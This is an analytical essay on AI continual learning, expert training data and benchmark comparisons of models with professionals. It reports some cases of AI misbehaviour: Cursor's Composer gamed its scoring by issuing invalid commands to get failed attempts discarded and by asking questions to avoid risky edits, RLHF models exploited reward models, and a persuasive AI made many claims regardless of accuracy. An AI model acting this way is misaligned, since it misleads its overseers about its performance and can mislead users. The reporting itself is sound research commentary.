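Cursor already trains models on what its users do. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how accepted and rejected suggestions become rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

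0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor can release a new version and collect data for the next training step in about two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. That is useful to programmers, and no textbook could have taught it, but it is much less than learning a profession.

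Cursor's Composer model, which takes on larger coding tasks, learns in a similar way from billions of tokens of use, with a new version as often as every five hours. In one test, the share of its edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor's records show whether the user kept an edit, a sign of success that a screen recording of a lawyer at work doesn't include. This sign is imperfect, because a programmer can keep code that contains a hidden bug.

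Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor scored it. Cursor at first discarded attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test. But users had to put up with the tricks until Cursor caught them.

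Chatbots could learn from their users' replies in a similar way. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes using self-distillation on real conversations, comparing a model's original answer with the one it would have given after seeing the user's next message. The trained model followed instructions better on standard tests. The method needs no paid experts, but many users ask chatbots about things they don't understand, so their replies are a poor substitute for expert judgement.

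### One firm's small sample

Patel points out that all the online learning systems released so far teach a model the same thing from huge numbers of users. A law firm has far less data, and it wants the model to learn things that apply only there. If its forty deal lawyers together finish ten memos a week, they produce about 500 a year. Dong and colleagues used at least 1,280 recorded games in each round of training on a simple puzzle. The firm would need more than two and a half years to collect that many memos for one round.

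Gou and colleagues' results are more encouraging. On a set of text games, five rounds of only four attempts per game raised the average score from 7.1 to 47. In the software experiment, they also had the teacher write more training material from the same records. When the material grew from about a sixth of the records' length to almost three times their length, the model kept 65% of the improvement, up from 32%. Extra computing power can therefore get more out of a small sample, though it can't resolve what the sample leaves unclear.

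A partner's comment that a memo is too long might apply only to that memo, or to one client, or to everything she reads. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) makes the general point that one reply from a user may call for several changes that apply in different situations, or may provide no reliable basis for a lasting change. A human trainee would probably ask the partner what she meant, and a model could too, as long as its training hasn't taught it to use questions to avoid work.

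### Forgetting, privacy and testing

A model that learns for years also has to keep its old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues found much less forgetting with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, but some loss remained, and they tested only three skills, far fewer than a career involves. A model also sometimes needs to replace what it knows. If a firm changes its warranty policy, a model trained with a method that preserves old habits very well could keep applying the old policy.

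Learning from many firms also creates confidentiality problems. A model that learned from one law firm's files about a planned takeover might reveal the plan to a lawyer on the other side. AI companies would have to renegotiate their promises not to train on business customers' data, and law firms might need consent from their clients. A separate model for each firm would reduce the danger but, like Davidson's exclusive deals, would lose the benefit of pooled experience. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert says in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that economies of scale push the leading developers towards serving many users with a few models.

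Lambert is more worried about individuals. He compares continual learning to TikTok, which can learn someone's interests within minutes, and thinks a highly capable model that adapted that quickly to private conversations would be close to dangerous. He would prefer models that remember past chats without changing their weights, or that learn on the user's own device.

Learning on the job also makes safety testing harder. In her talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan warns that many methods for testing and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. Cursor runs each new version of Composer through automatic tests before release. GitHub describes a slower process for its own editing model, testing each new version offline, then with staff, and then with a small share of users. If a developer kept separate models for 1,000 firms and updated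 each one weekly, it would have 52,000 versions a year to test. Automatic checks could handle that number, but thoroughly investigating each version for dangerous behaviour would be impractical. Amodei has suggested that leaving out continual learning might be one way to make AI safer.

### Patel's picture of late 2027

Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI could work alongside someone for a full week and then get a thumbs up or down from them. After a thumbs up, the developer would distil what the AI had learned into the base model, perhaps with some dreaming as well. Each round would teach the AI skills close to those it already had, and its abilities would gradually spread well beyond the tasks its developer had trained it on. Most improvement would come from use after release.

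Much of this depends on the weekly thumbs up, which is a weak check on what the model learned. A lawyer may approve a memo on Friday and discover two years later that it missed an important clause. By then the base model would have learned the mistake along with everything useful from that week.

Lambert thinks true continual learning would take a scientific breakthrough that nobody can schedule. The self-distillation experiments of 2026, which came after he wrote this, make it look less remote than he suggested. But they used small models, games, or tasks the model had already practised, so they don't show whether the method would work across an economy.

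Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the brain, has a more fundamental objection. He accepts that self-distillation would be a form of continual learning, since it changes the weights. But he believes that language models can't fluently use a large set of unfamiliar, connected concepts that appear only in their context, because they need to have seen the concepts used properly many times in training. If he's right, the teacher would be weakest on the knowledge most worth passing on. He also predicts that language models working without outside help won't be able to invent useful new concepts and train themselves to use them.

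That last prediction is a bigger problem for dreaming than for learning from users, because users keep supplying information the model didn't have. A firm's habits are also rarely as unfamiliar as a new branch of mathematics. A model that already understands contracts and office politics may need only a few facts to work out how a particular partner thinks. Byrnes's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that AI will invent new sciences on its own than against the idea that it will slowly get better at a job.

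Patel's date still looks early. By late 2027, developers could plausibly have more systems that, like Cursor's, learn common habits from millions of users, and could use notes to record what is particular to each firm. Teaching one model many different lessons from a week with each user would also require new contracts with the firms involved and a reliable way to learn from small samples.

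## How the best models compare with experts on professional work

How much developers still need experts depends partly on how good their models already are. Once a model does an occupation's work as well as the experts who trained it, further progress has to come from better experts, from combining many experts' judgements, or from results and experience on the job. If the model still fails at most of that work, ordinary examples from experts may still improve it a lot. Telling which case applies requires giving people and models the same tasks and grading them the same way, but few tests include people.

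### Side-by-side comparisons in 44 occupations

The broadest test comparing models with experts on professional work is OpenAI's *GDPval*. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and estate agents. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of American GDP and chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the largest total pay in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real assignments into 1,320 tasks and supplied the finished work for each. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write staff instructions for booking its guest lodging. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

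Human graders judged only 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a professional. Each comparison takes over an hour. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. A later conference poster for *GDPval* gives roughly 74% for the top model, which seems to be the newest figure clearly from human graders. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for that model, without specifying whether people or software did the grading.

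Because ties count for the model, a model as good as the experts would score slightly above 50%. If graders called one in ten comparisons a tie, two equally good professionals would each win or tie 55% of the time. So 47.6% was a little further below parity than it looks, but 74% is still well above parity.

Two graders looking at the same work agreed only 71% of the time. (OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the human graders 66% of the time.) Random disagreement can't explain a result of 74%, though, because it pulls scores towards 50%. In a simplified version without ties, where each grader independently picks the better piece with probability a, two graders agree with probability

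a² + (1 − a)²

If graders are equally accurate and make errors independently, an agreement rate of 71% implies that each picks the better work about 82% of the time. A model whose work was really better in 87% of cases would then win about 74% of comparisons.

A bias that graders share is more worrying, since it doesn't average out. Graders considered style and layout as well as accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance. Prompting GPT-5 to check its formatting, along with some other changes to its set-up, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Better formatting does improve a slide deck, but it has little to do with professional knowledge.

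A win rate also counts a slightly dull report and a dangerous one as the same kind of loss. OpenAI had other professionals review the comparisons that GPT-5 lost, and they rated about 3% of its losing work catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures made up nearly 2% of everything it produced. A law firm would fire an associate who failed this badly on about one in fifty assignments, however good the rest was. Newer models may well do better.

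Scores on the public GDPval tasks may overstate how well models do on similar work. On an additional set written by Mercor, Claude Opus 5 scored 62.9%, compared with 85.6% on the public tasks. Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% to 61.8%, while Claude Fable 5 fell less, from 78.6% to 65.3%. Mercor's tasks may be harder, and Mercor has an interest in selling new tasks. But difficulty alone would probably have lowered the three scores by more similar amounts. Some developers may have tuned their models on tasks like the public ones, which anyone can download.

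### Ratings without people

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks to answer a different question. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares one model's work with another's and converts the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The ratings R predict how often model A's work beats model B's:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

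In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's ratings with 1866. The scale is set by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, and the 266-point gap means Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons between the two. No professionals from the 44 occupations take part, so the ratings can't show whether either model is better than a professional.

OpenAI itself has moved towards this measure. Its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GDPval-AA ratings but no win rate against professionals, so it is becoming harder to track how models compare with people just as models have overtaken them.

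### Twelve accountants and four tasks

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with 12 licensed accountants whom Mercor hired for the study. Barton calls them junior, though they averaged about five and a half years' experience. They did four exercises in closing a company's books at the end of a month. In each, they searched the company's files for the right numbers, did the calculations and filled in a table of results.

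The accountants averaged about 37% on the tasks' grading criteria. Individual attempts scored from 0% to about 90%, and most took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Barton estimates that it cost $0.21 for each criterion it met, against $10.35 for the accountants. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model's perfect score without their help left no room for improvement.

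The gap in scores is probably much larger than the gap in accounting knowledge. To catch AI models, the experts who wrote the original tasks included realistic requirements that are easy to miss and that build on one another, so a single overlooked number could ruin most of the answer. An accountant who handles each of ten such requirements correctly 90% of the time gets all ten right in only 35% of attempts, while one who is 99.5% reliable does so in 95%. The experts expected low scores from accountants too, predicting 30% for a junior one and 55% for a mid-level one.

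Four tasks are also a very small sample. A model that failed 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting all 20 attempts perfect, and repeating the same four tasks reveals little about how it would do on others. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company, and the exercises involved no contact with clients. Barton acknowledges these limits and says the tasks happened to test what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions.

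Mercor had simplified the four tasks from a much harder test, which Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) describe in *APEX-Accounting*. Forty-two experts with a median of 11 years' experience created the full test, which has 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies. The grader is a language model, which agreed with the majority of three human experts on 97.1% of the criteria they checked.

According to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 5 meets only 54.5% of the criteria on these tasks, and the leading model, Opus 5.5, meets 61.8%. Models complete whole tasks much less often. In July, no model completed more than 21.5% of the tasks even once in eight attempts, and none completed more than 2.6% all eight times. For each of the three best models, Benchek and colleagues attributed 59% to 79% of failures to faulty reasoning. Models did well on professional accounting exams years earlier,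 with GPT-4 averaging 85.1% on four of them in 2023.

An experienced accountant working alone might well score below the model's 61.8%. Barton points out that some benchmark tasks now take several experts tens of hours to build, and that one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. The comparison with 12 accountants shows that Claude can beat people at a short version of the work, while the full test shows that it makes many mistakes on a long one. Neither result shows how a good accounting department would score given a week.

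### Tests written by experts

The same problem affects *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), Mercor's test of banking, consulting and legal work. Teams of professionals acted out client projects for five to ten days, with one of them playing the customer. They then wrote 480 tasks based on the emails, spreadsheets and documents from those projects. The 256 experts who contributed had an average of almost 13 years' experience. In January the best model completed 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt.

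Mercor's *APEX newsletter* now puts Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, but comparing that score with earlier scores for completing whole tasks overstates the rise. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* explains that the current leaderboard ranks models by the share of criteria they meet, which is easier than completing whole tasks. The best model in January scored 39.5% on that measure. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) revised the test in September and stopped rewarding noncommittal answers (*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*).

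A doubling within a year is still very fast. Mercor licenses more than 50,000 tasks built by the same network of experts, so developers can buy very similar work to train their models on. If that is how they raised their scores, the result is good evidence that models can learn expertise in banking, consulting and law when someone pays for the data, but weaker evidence about professions for which nobody has bought such data. Experts did attempt 96 of the test's tasks, which they hadn't written, to check that the tasks were possible and the grading fair. But the model's score of 82.4% is the share of criteria it met, and doesn't mean that it beats 82% of bankers.

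Academic tests sometimes have a clearer human score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, experts with doctorates get 65% right, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI reports 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. In OpenAI's comparison from April 2026, the best scores were 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 without tools and 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro with them, and developers have released stronger models since. No single person knows all these fields, so 58.7% is probably far above any individual's score, but the people who wrote the questions collectively know more of the answers.

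FrontierMath Tier 4 is a test made up of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model, which leaves the test almost no room to measure further progress. Part of the rise from earlier scores is due to Epoch AI, which runs the test, correcting errors in it during 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the original version in April, and OpenAI's July table lists its score on the corrected version as 72.5%.

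### Persuasion, which has no answer key

All these tests rely on an expert's idea of a good answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), mostly from Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, measured persuasion, for which people can't write an answer key. They judged persuaders by how far the other person's opinion moved, which is close to the grounded reward that Silver and Sutton recommend.

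AI systems and human persuaders held typed conversations about policy questions with people in Britain. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. Professional fundraisers, who had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, trailed the AI by 5.9 points. The researchers also gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children, a charity the fundraisers' firm had worked for over several years. The fundraisers increased donations by about 7p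 per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by about 21p.

The AI's lead seems to come largely from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters, some of the best in the world, took about a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers then coached the debaters for eight hours, let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, and limited the AI to roughly human speed and length. Under those conditions, the AI argued about as well as the debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

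Without the limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI was effective partly because it made many claims whether or not they were accurate, which a lawyer advising a client would have to avoid. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's advantage over the unrelated chat had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The experiments covered only typed conversations between strangers, who couldn't draw on tone of voice or an existing relationship.

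### Work that models still fail

One model's results can look like mastery or near-total failure depending on the test, as GPT-5.5's show.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5's score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer difficult science questions | 93.6% | OpenAI |
| GDPval | Produce a specified piece of professional work | 84.9% (wins or ties) | OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer academic questions from many fields | 52.2% | OpenAI |
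| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out long professional workflows | 46.9% | OpenAI |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete a freelance project | 6.3% | The Decoder |

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real projects from the freelance market. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they cover 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each. Many involve architecture, 3D models, video or audio. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

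The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% on a test of freelance jobs. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test began, less than eight months earlier. Evaluators could judge only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the American government restricted access to the model, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.

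Scale Labs, which helped to create the index, says that its evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. But evaluators agree easily when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The low scores are probably right, since most failures seem to be obvious, but the agreement rate doesn't show that evaluators can judge close cases reliably.

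GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a professional's, so most of the gap between 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the index probably comes from differences in the tasks. The index's freelance projects take more than three times as long on average, and models' win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer. Many of the projects also require design or animation software. A model that can't operate a 3D modelling program will fail an architect's project however much it knows about buildings, so the index measures skill with tools as well as professional judgement. A developer would count a lack of either as missing coverage, but hiring more architects to write rubrics would fix only the lack of judgement.

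Agents' Last Exam covers professional work in 55 fields. OpenAI reported the best model's score, for GPT-5.6 Sol, as 53.6 in the text of its July announcement and 52.7% in the table. Claude Fable 5 scored 40.5%, lower than GPT-5.5, but on the Remote Labor Index it scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.5. Both tests use long professional projects, yet they rank these two models in opposite orders, so neither measures professional ability in general.

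A model's score can depend as much on the grading rules as on the tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of routine business workflows. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the same model 60% on its own version, probably because that version gives credit for each objective completed. On another test, which requires reasoning over professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts. Partial-credit scores are useful to an employer who can use a memo that is 80% right, but a buyer about to sign a contract will care how often the model meets every criterion.

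### Work that someone has already defined

The best models now probably match or beat a typical experienced professional in many occupations on clearly specified assignments that need only a computer and take a few hours. On that work, models have little or no room left to improve by learning from ordinary professionals. The tests don't compare models with the best person in each field, except in debating. We also can't tell from them whether a model learned the work from paid experts, published text or practice.

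But whoever writes a task like this has already done part of the professional's job. The lawyer who writes a due-diligence task has decided that change-of-control clauses matter, put the right contracts in the folder and said what the memo should cover. OpenAI tested how much such guidance helps by removing it from GDPval's prompts, leaving them at 42% of their original length. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

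GDPval also excludes work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, private personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. These are much the same areas that Patel, Reed and Mechanize say developers haven't captured, so a high score on GDPval is weak evidence against their claim. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, *APEX-Agents* and the Remote Labor Index for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect models with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to show that AI can do a whole job.

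In text-based work, the gaps may close without developers hiring experts separately for each skill. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), covering more than 6,000 tasks that a language model could attempt in text. They found that AI has mostly improved gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. More jumps would be likely if models improved only at the skills for which developers had just bought data. The finding doesn't extend to design and animation, where models are weakest.

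Even a model that matches professionals still needs someone to check its work. On GDPval's 220 public tasks, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. OpenAI estimates the time for someone who tries the model once and redoes whatever falls short as

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the share of the model's work that is good enough. For GPT-5, with w at 39%, this was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If w rises to 74% and nothing else changes, it is 1.85 times as fast. If the model's work is always good enough, it is about 3.6 times as fast, and review takes up 96% of the time that remains.

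## What another batch of expert data still buys

A developer deciding whether to hire more lawyers needs to know how much the model will improve for each extra hour of their work. The model's score against professionals doesn't show how much more it could learn from them. Researchers have measured this improvement mostly on general chat, mathematics and following instructions, and much less on professional work. The results differ a lot between worked examples, preference data and practice tasks.

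### Worked examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a small number of worked examples can be enough to fine-tune a model well. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 examples, including 750 from web forums and how-to articles and 200 they wrote themselves. On 300 test requests, crowd workers rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and usually preferred them to those of a version fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

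Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn almost everything in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them the style of a helpful assistant. They found that returns fell sharply when they added examples without adding variety, but a small addition could still help a lot if it supplied something new. Their 1,000 fine-tuning examples contained no conversations, and adding 30 conversations made the model much better at holding one.

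But the crowd workers judged which answer they preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer if it reads well. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school mathematics. The specialised models did far better at their tasks, but GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the general model's mathematics answers, though many were wrong. So the plateau in LIMA may largely be a plateau in style, and a thousand general examples could teach a model to sound like a deal lawyer without making it better at finding clause 14.

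A newer reason to expect falling returns is that today's models often write better examples than the people hired to teach them. Suppose a developer keeps a professional's work for training only when graders prefer it to the model's own attempt. When the best model on *GDPval* won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, the developer could have kept about half of the work it paid for. At the later figure of 74%, it could keep about a quarter. At seven hours a task, the labour per usable example would have risen from about 13 hours to 27.

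Experts can avoid some of this waste by correcting the model's draft instead of starting from scratch. That works only while they can find something to correct. They may find little in a one-day assignment, but they should find plenty in the long accounting and freelance projects that models still fail.

### Preference data

A developer can expand preference data by adding comparisons to train the reward model, or by adding requests for the main model to train on, with the reward model scoring its responses. The two kinds of data bring different returns.

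Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested both. They gave a nine-billion-parameter model more than 200,000 requests to practise on. Its scores in mathematics and coding rose quickly at first and then barely moved, although its rewards from the reward model kept rising. Larger models benefited less from the same reward model, with the average gain falling from 4.4% for the smallest model to 1.9% for one with 200 billion parameters.

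The reward model itself kept improving with more data. Hou and colleagues trained it on solutions to growing shares of about 11,000 mathematics questions, from an eighth to all of them, and its ability to pick good answers rose almost in a straight line. New questions helped more than extra solutions to the old ones. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so this is evidence that variety helps, but it is weak evidence about lawyers' preferences.

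ByteDance researchers found the same plateau on a larger scale. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million practice requests to an original one million and got no improvement. On about 90% of the new requests, the reward model rated the answers above reference answers that were supposed to be the best available. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references, because the model being trained had learned tricks that raised its score.

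They then kept only the tenth of requests with the lowest scores, which were harder and less open to such tricks, and started the training with coding and mathematics. The new model beat one trained on the original million by 1.1 points on one set of tests. This small gain came from discarding most of the new requests. The five million came mainly from open sources and added little that the model still needed to learn.

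Better labels can make a bigger difference. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets. A reward model trained on 12 million unchecked comparisons did no better than the model they had started with. When they instead used comparisons filtered with human labels and AI judges, the model kept improving as the data grew.

They also varied how carefully the same group of annotators worked. The reward model began with an average score of 71.0.

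| What the annotators had | Score afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Guidelines for each comparison as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Search engines, AI tools and a strict checking procedure as well | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Careful checking therefore produced eight times the gain of a quick judgement. For the due-diligence lawyer, careful checking means comparing both memos with the contracts instead of picking the one that reads better. This takes longer, and Liu and colleagues don't report the gain per hour. A better reward model also doesn't guarantee an equally large improvement in the memos. Hou and colleagues found that the main model's gains were much smaller than those its reward model could achieve by choosing among many answers.

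### How quickly more comparisons stop helping

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how returns fall when a developer keeps buying comparisons of the same kind. In their mathematical model, the most that preference data can improve the average answer is

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, and σ is how much answers vary in quality. K is how far training may move the model from its original behaviour, and p is the share of compared answers relevant to a new request.

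M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only a share p of those are relevant. At best, the developer learns from the comparisons which relevant answer is best. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten random drafts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. Each tenfold increase in drafts helps less than the one before.

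To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each request. The improvement closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The table shows what that curve implies, with the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons set to 100. The last two rows go beyond their data.

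| Comparisons | Improvement over 600 comparisons |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 41 |
| 60,000 | 77 |
| 300,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 130 |
| 30 million | 159 |

Suppose an expert takes five minutes over each comparison and earns $111 an hour, the average that Mercor advertises, according to Dagens PS. The first 300,000 comparisons would cost about $2.8 million. Reaching three million would cost another $25 million, for less than a third of the measured improvement.

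Returns fall, but the exact curve is less certain. A logarithm, which gives the same gain for each tenfold increase, fitted the results for the smallest reward models about as well. A large AI model supplied all the labels, so nobody has yet checked the curve against human judgements.

Under this formula, a developer could also mistake its own settings for a limit on what experts can teach. If K is 5, the bound stops rising once the comparisons cover about 150 relevant answers. Buying more comparisons would then appear useless until the developer let training change the model further.

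The curve applies to one model and one kind of request. Comparisons of tax memos may start a new curve for a model trained only on comparisons of merger memos, and a stronger model produces better answers for experts to compare. There is good evidence that a developer gains less and less from more of the same preferences, but this doesn't mean experts' preferences in general have stopped being useful.

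### The 874-task experiment

Mercor has published a test of its own practice tasks, run with Applied Compute, a company that trains models with RL. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes training GLM 4.6, an openly available Chinese model, on 874 expert tasks set in 50 fictional workplaces. The model went through the tasks once, without first learning from worked examples. Mercor then tested it on the 480 banking, consulting and legal tasks in *APEX-Agents*, none of which it had trained on.

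During training, the share of tasks the model completed on a single attempt nearly doubled from 3.8%. In corporate law, the share tripled. Foody and colleagues say that the improvement was roughly linear and that more data would probably keep helping.

Doubling from 3.8% is a gain of about four percentage points, or roughly 18 more tasks out of 480. The trained model still failed more than 92% of the time. The gain is probably real, since a difference that large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such comparisons, even if the model had just one attempt at each task. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, 874 tasks would cost between $175,000 and $1.75 million, or about $46,000 to $460,000 per percentage point.

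We can infer much less from the straight line about the next 874 tasks. Two invented curves illustrate this. Both start at 3.8% and reach 7.6% after 874 tasks, but one is a straight line and the other is an S-curve with a ceiling of 11.4%, shaped like those Khatri and colleagues found in mathematics.

| Tasks | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 437 | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| 874 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
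| 1,748 | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| 3,496 | 19.0% | 10.9% |

With up to 874 training tasks, the two models' success rates never differ by more than about half a percentage point, or two or three test tasks, which is too little to tell them apart reliably from one run. With four times as many training tasks, one model succeeds almost twice as often as the other.

A single run also can't separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more training, because both increase together. Mercor could have trained one copy of the model on all 874 tasks once and another on half of them twice. If the two had done equally well, the extra 437 tasks would have added little. Training a third copy on AI-written tasks would have shown how much the experts contributed. Foody and colleagues report neither comparison.

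The main example suggests that some of the gain came from better working habits. The task was to decide whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with American tax law. The original model read a few documents, assumed the payments matched each owner's stake, and wrongly concluded in a polished memo that the company was largely compliant. The trained model looked up the relevant sections of the tax code, calculated the payments, and found that one shareholder had received too much.

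GLM 4.6 could presumably compare two columns of figures before the training, so it mainly learned to check them. This habit is valuable in a lawyer, but a model may need to learn it only once. If most of the improvement came from such habits, returns could fall quickly after the first thousand tasks. They could also be much lower for a leading model that already checks its figures.

Mercor also had a financial interest in the result, because it sold the kind of data it was testing. Its experts wrote both the practice tasks and the test, so the model may have improved partly by getting used to Mercor's file systems and grading style. The experiment is decent evidence that a few hundred expert tasks can help a weak model, but poor evidence that returns stay constant.

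### Human rubrics and repeated practice

A study of rubrics by Zhang and colleagues (2026) comes closer to testing how returns change with the amount of expert data. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that they found additional AI-written rubrics helped less and less, while additional human-written rubrics kept improving results. With the same judge, grading was also about 27 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics.

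If this holds for professional work, a developer can't replace a lawyer's rubric with a thousand cheaper ones written by a model. The model's rubrics may keep repeating criteria it already uses, such as whether the clause is cited correctly. A lawyer might add that the client has to get consent before closing, a requirement that more rubrics like the model's would still miss.

In one small experiment, training on the same expert tasks stopped helping after three passes. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a four-billion-parameter model on about 320 requests, with experts' criteria for scoring the answers. The model's average score on those requests rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. The training settings may have caused the decline, but a developer that sees this pattern would probably do better to buy a new batch than to keep repeating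 the old one.

### Learning from tasks the model already solves

Practice tasks also lose value as the model improves. Barber and Denain heard that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A task the model always solves gives ordinary RL nothing to reinforce. If models could still learn from old tasks, developers would need fewer new ones.

In *Learning from Saturated Data*, ETH Zurich researchers Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) had a small model answer each question eight times and kept the questions it got right every time. Correct answers can still differ in how clear or reliable their reasoning is, so the researchers ranked the answers and trained the model to prefer the better ones.

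They compared several ways of ranking. In one, the model judged pairs of its own answers. In another, they used the model's uncertainty as it wrote, measured at each token as

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If the model is torn equally between two tokens, H is 0.69. If it gives one of them a probability of 99%, H is 0.06. The researchers averaged H over each answer and ranked the answers with the lowest average highest, on the theory that steady reasoning is usually better reasoning.

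This worked well on long sums. The original model got 10.6% of a harder test set right, and training it to imitate its own correct answers raised the score to 19.4%. Training it on the ranking by uncertainty raised the score to 29.3%, or to 22.4% when the researchers used only sums easier than those in the test.

The results were weaker on school math word problems, where the original model scored 67.8%. The best use of the uncertainty ranking raised this to 71.2%, and a ranking by a much larger model raised it to 75.5%. One training method cut the score to 55.4% when the model ranked its own answers. The model's rankings tended slightly to disagree with the larger model's, so training reinforced some of its worse reasoning.

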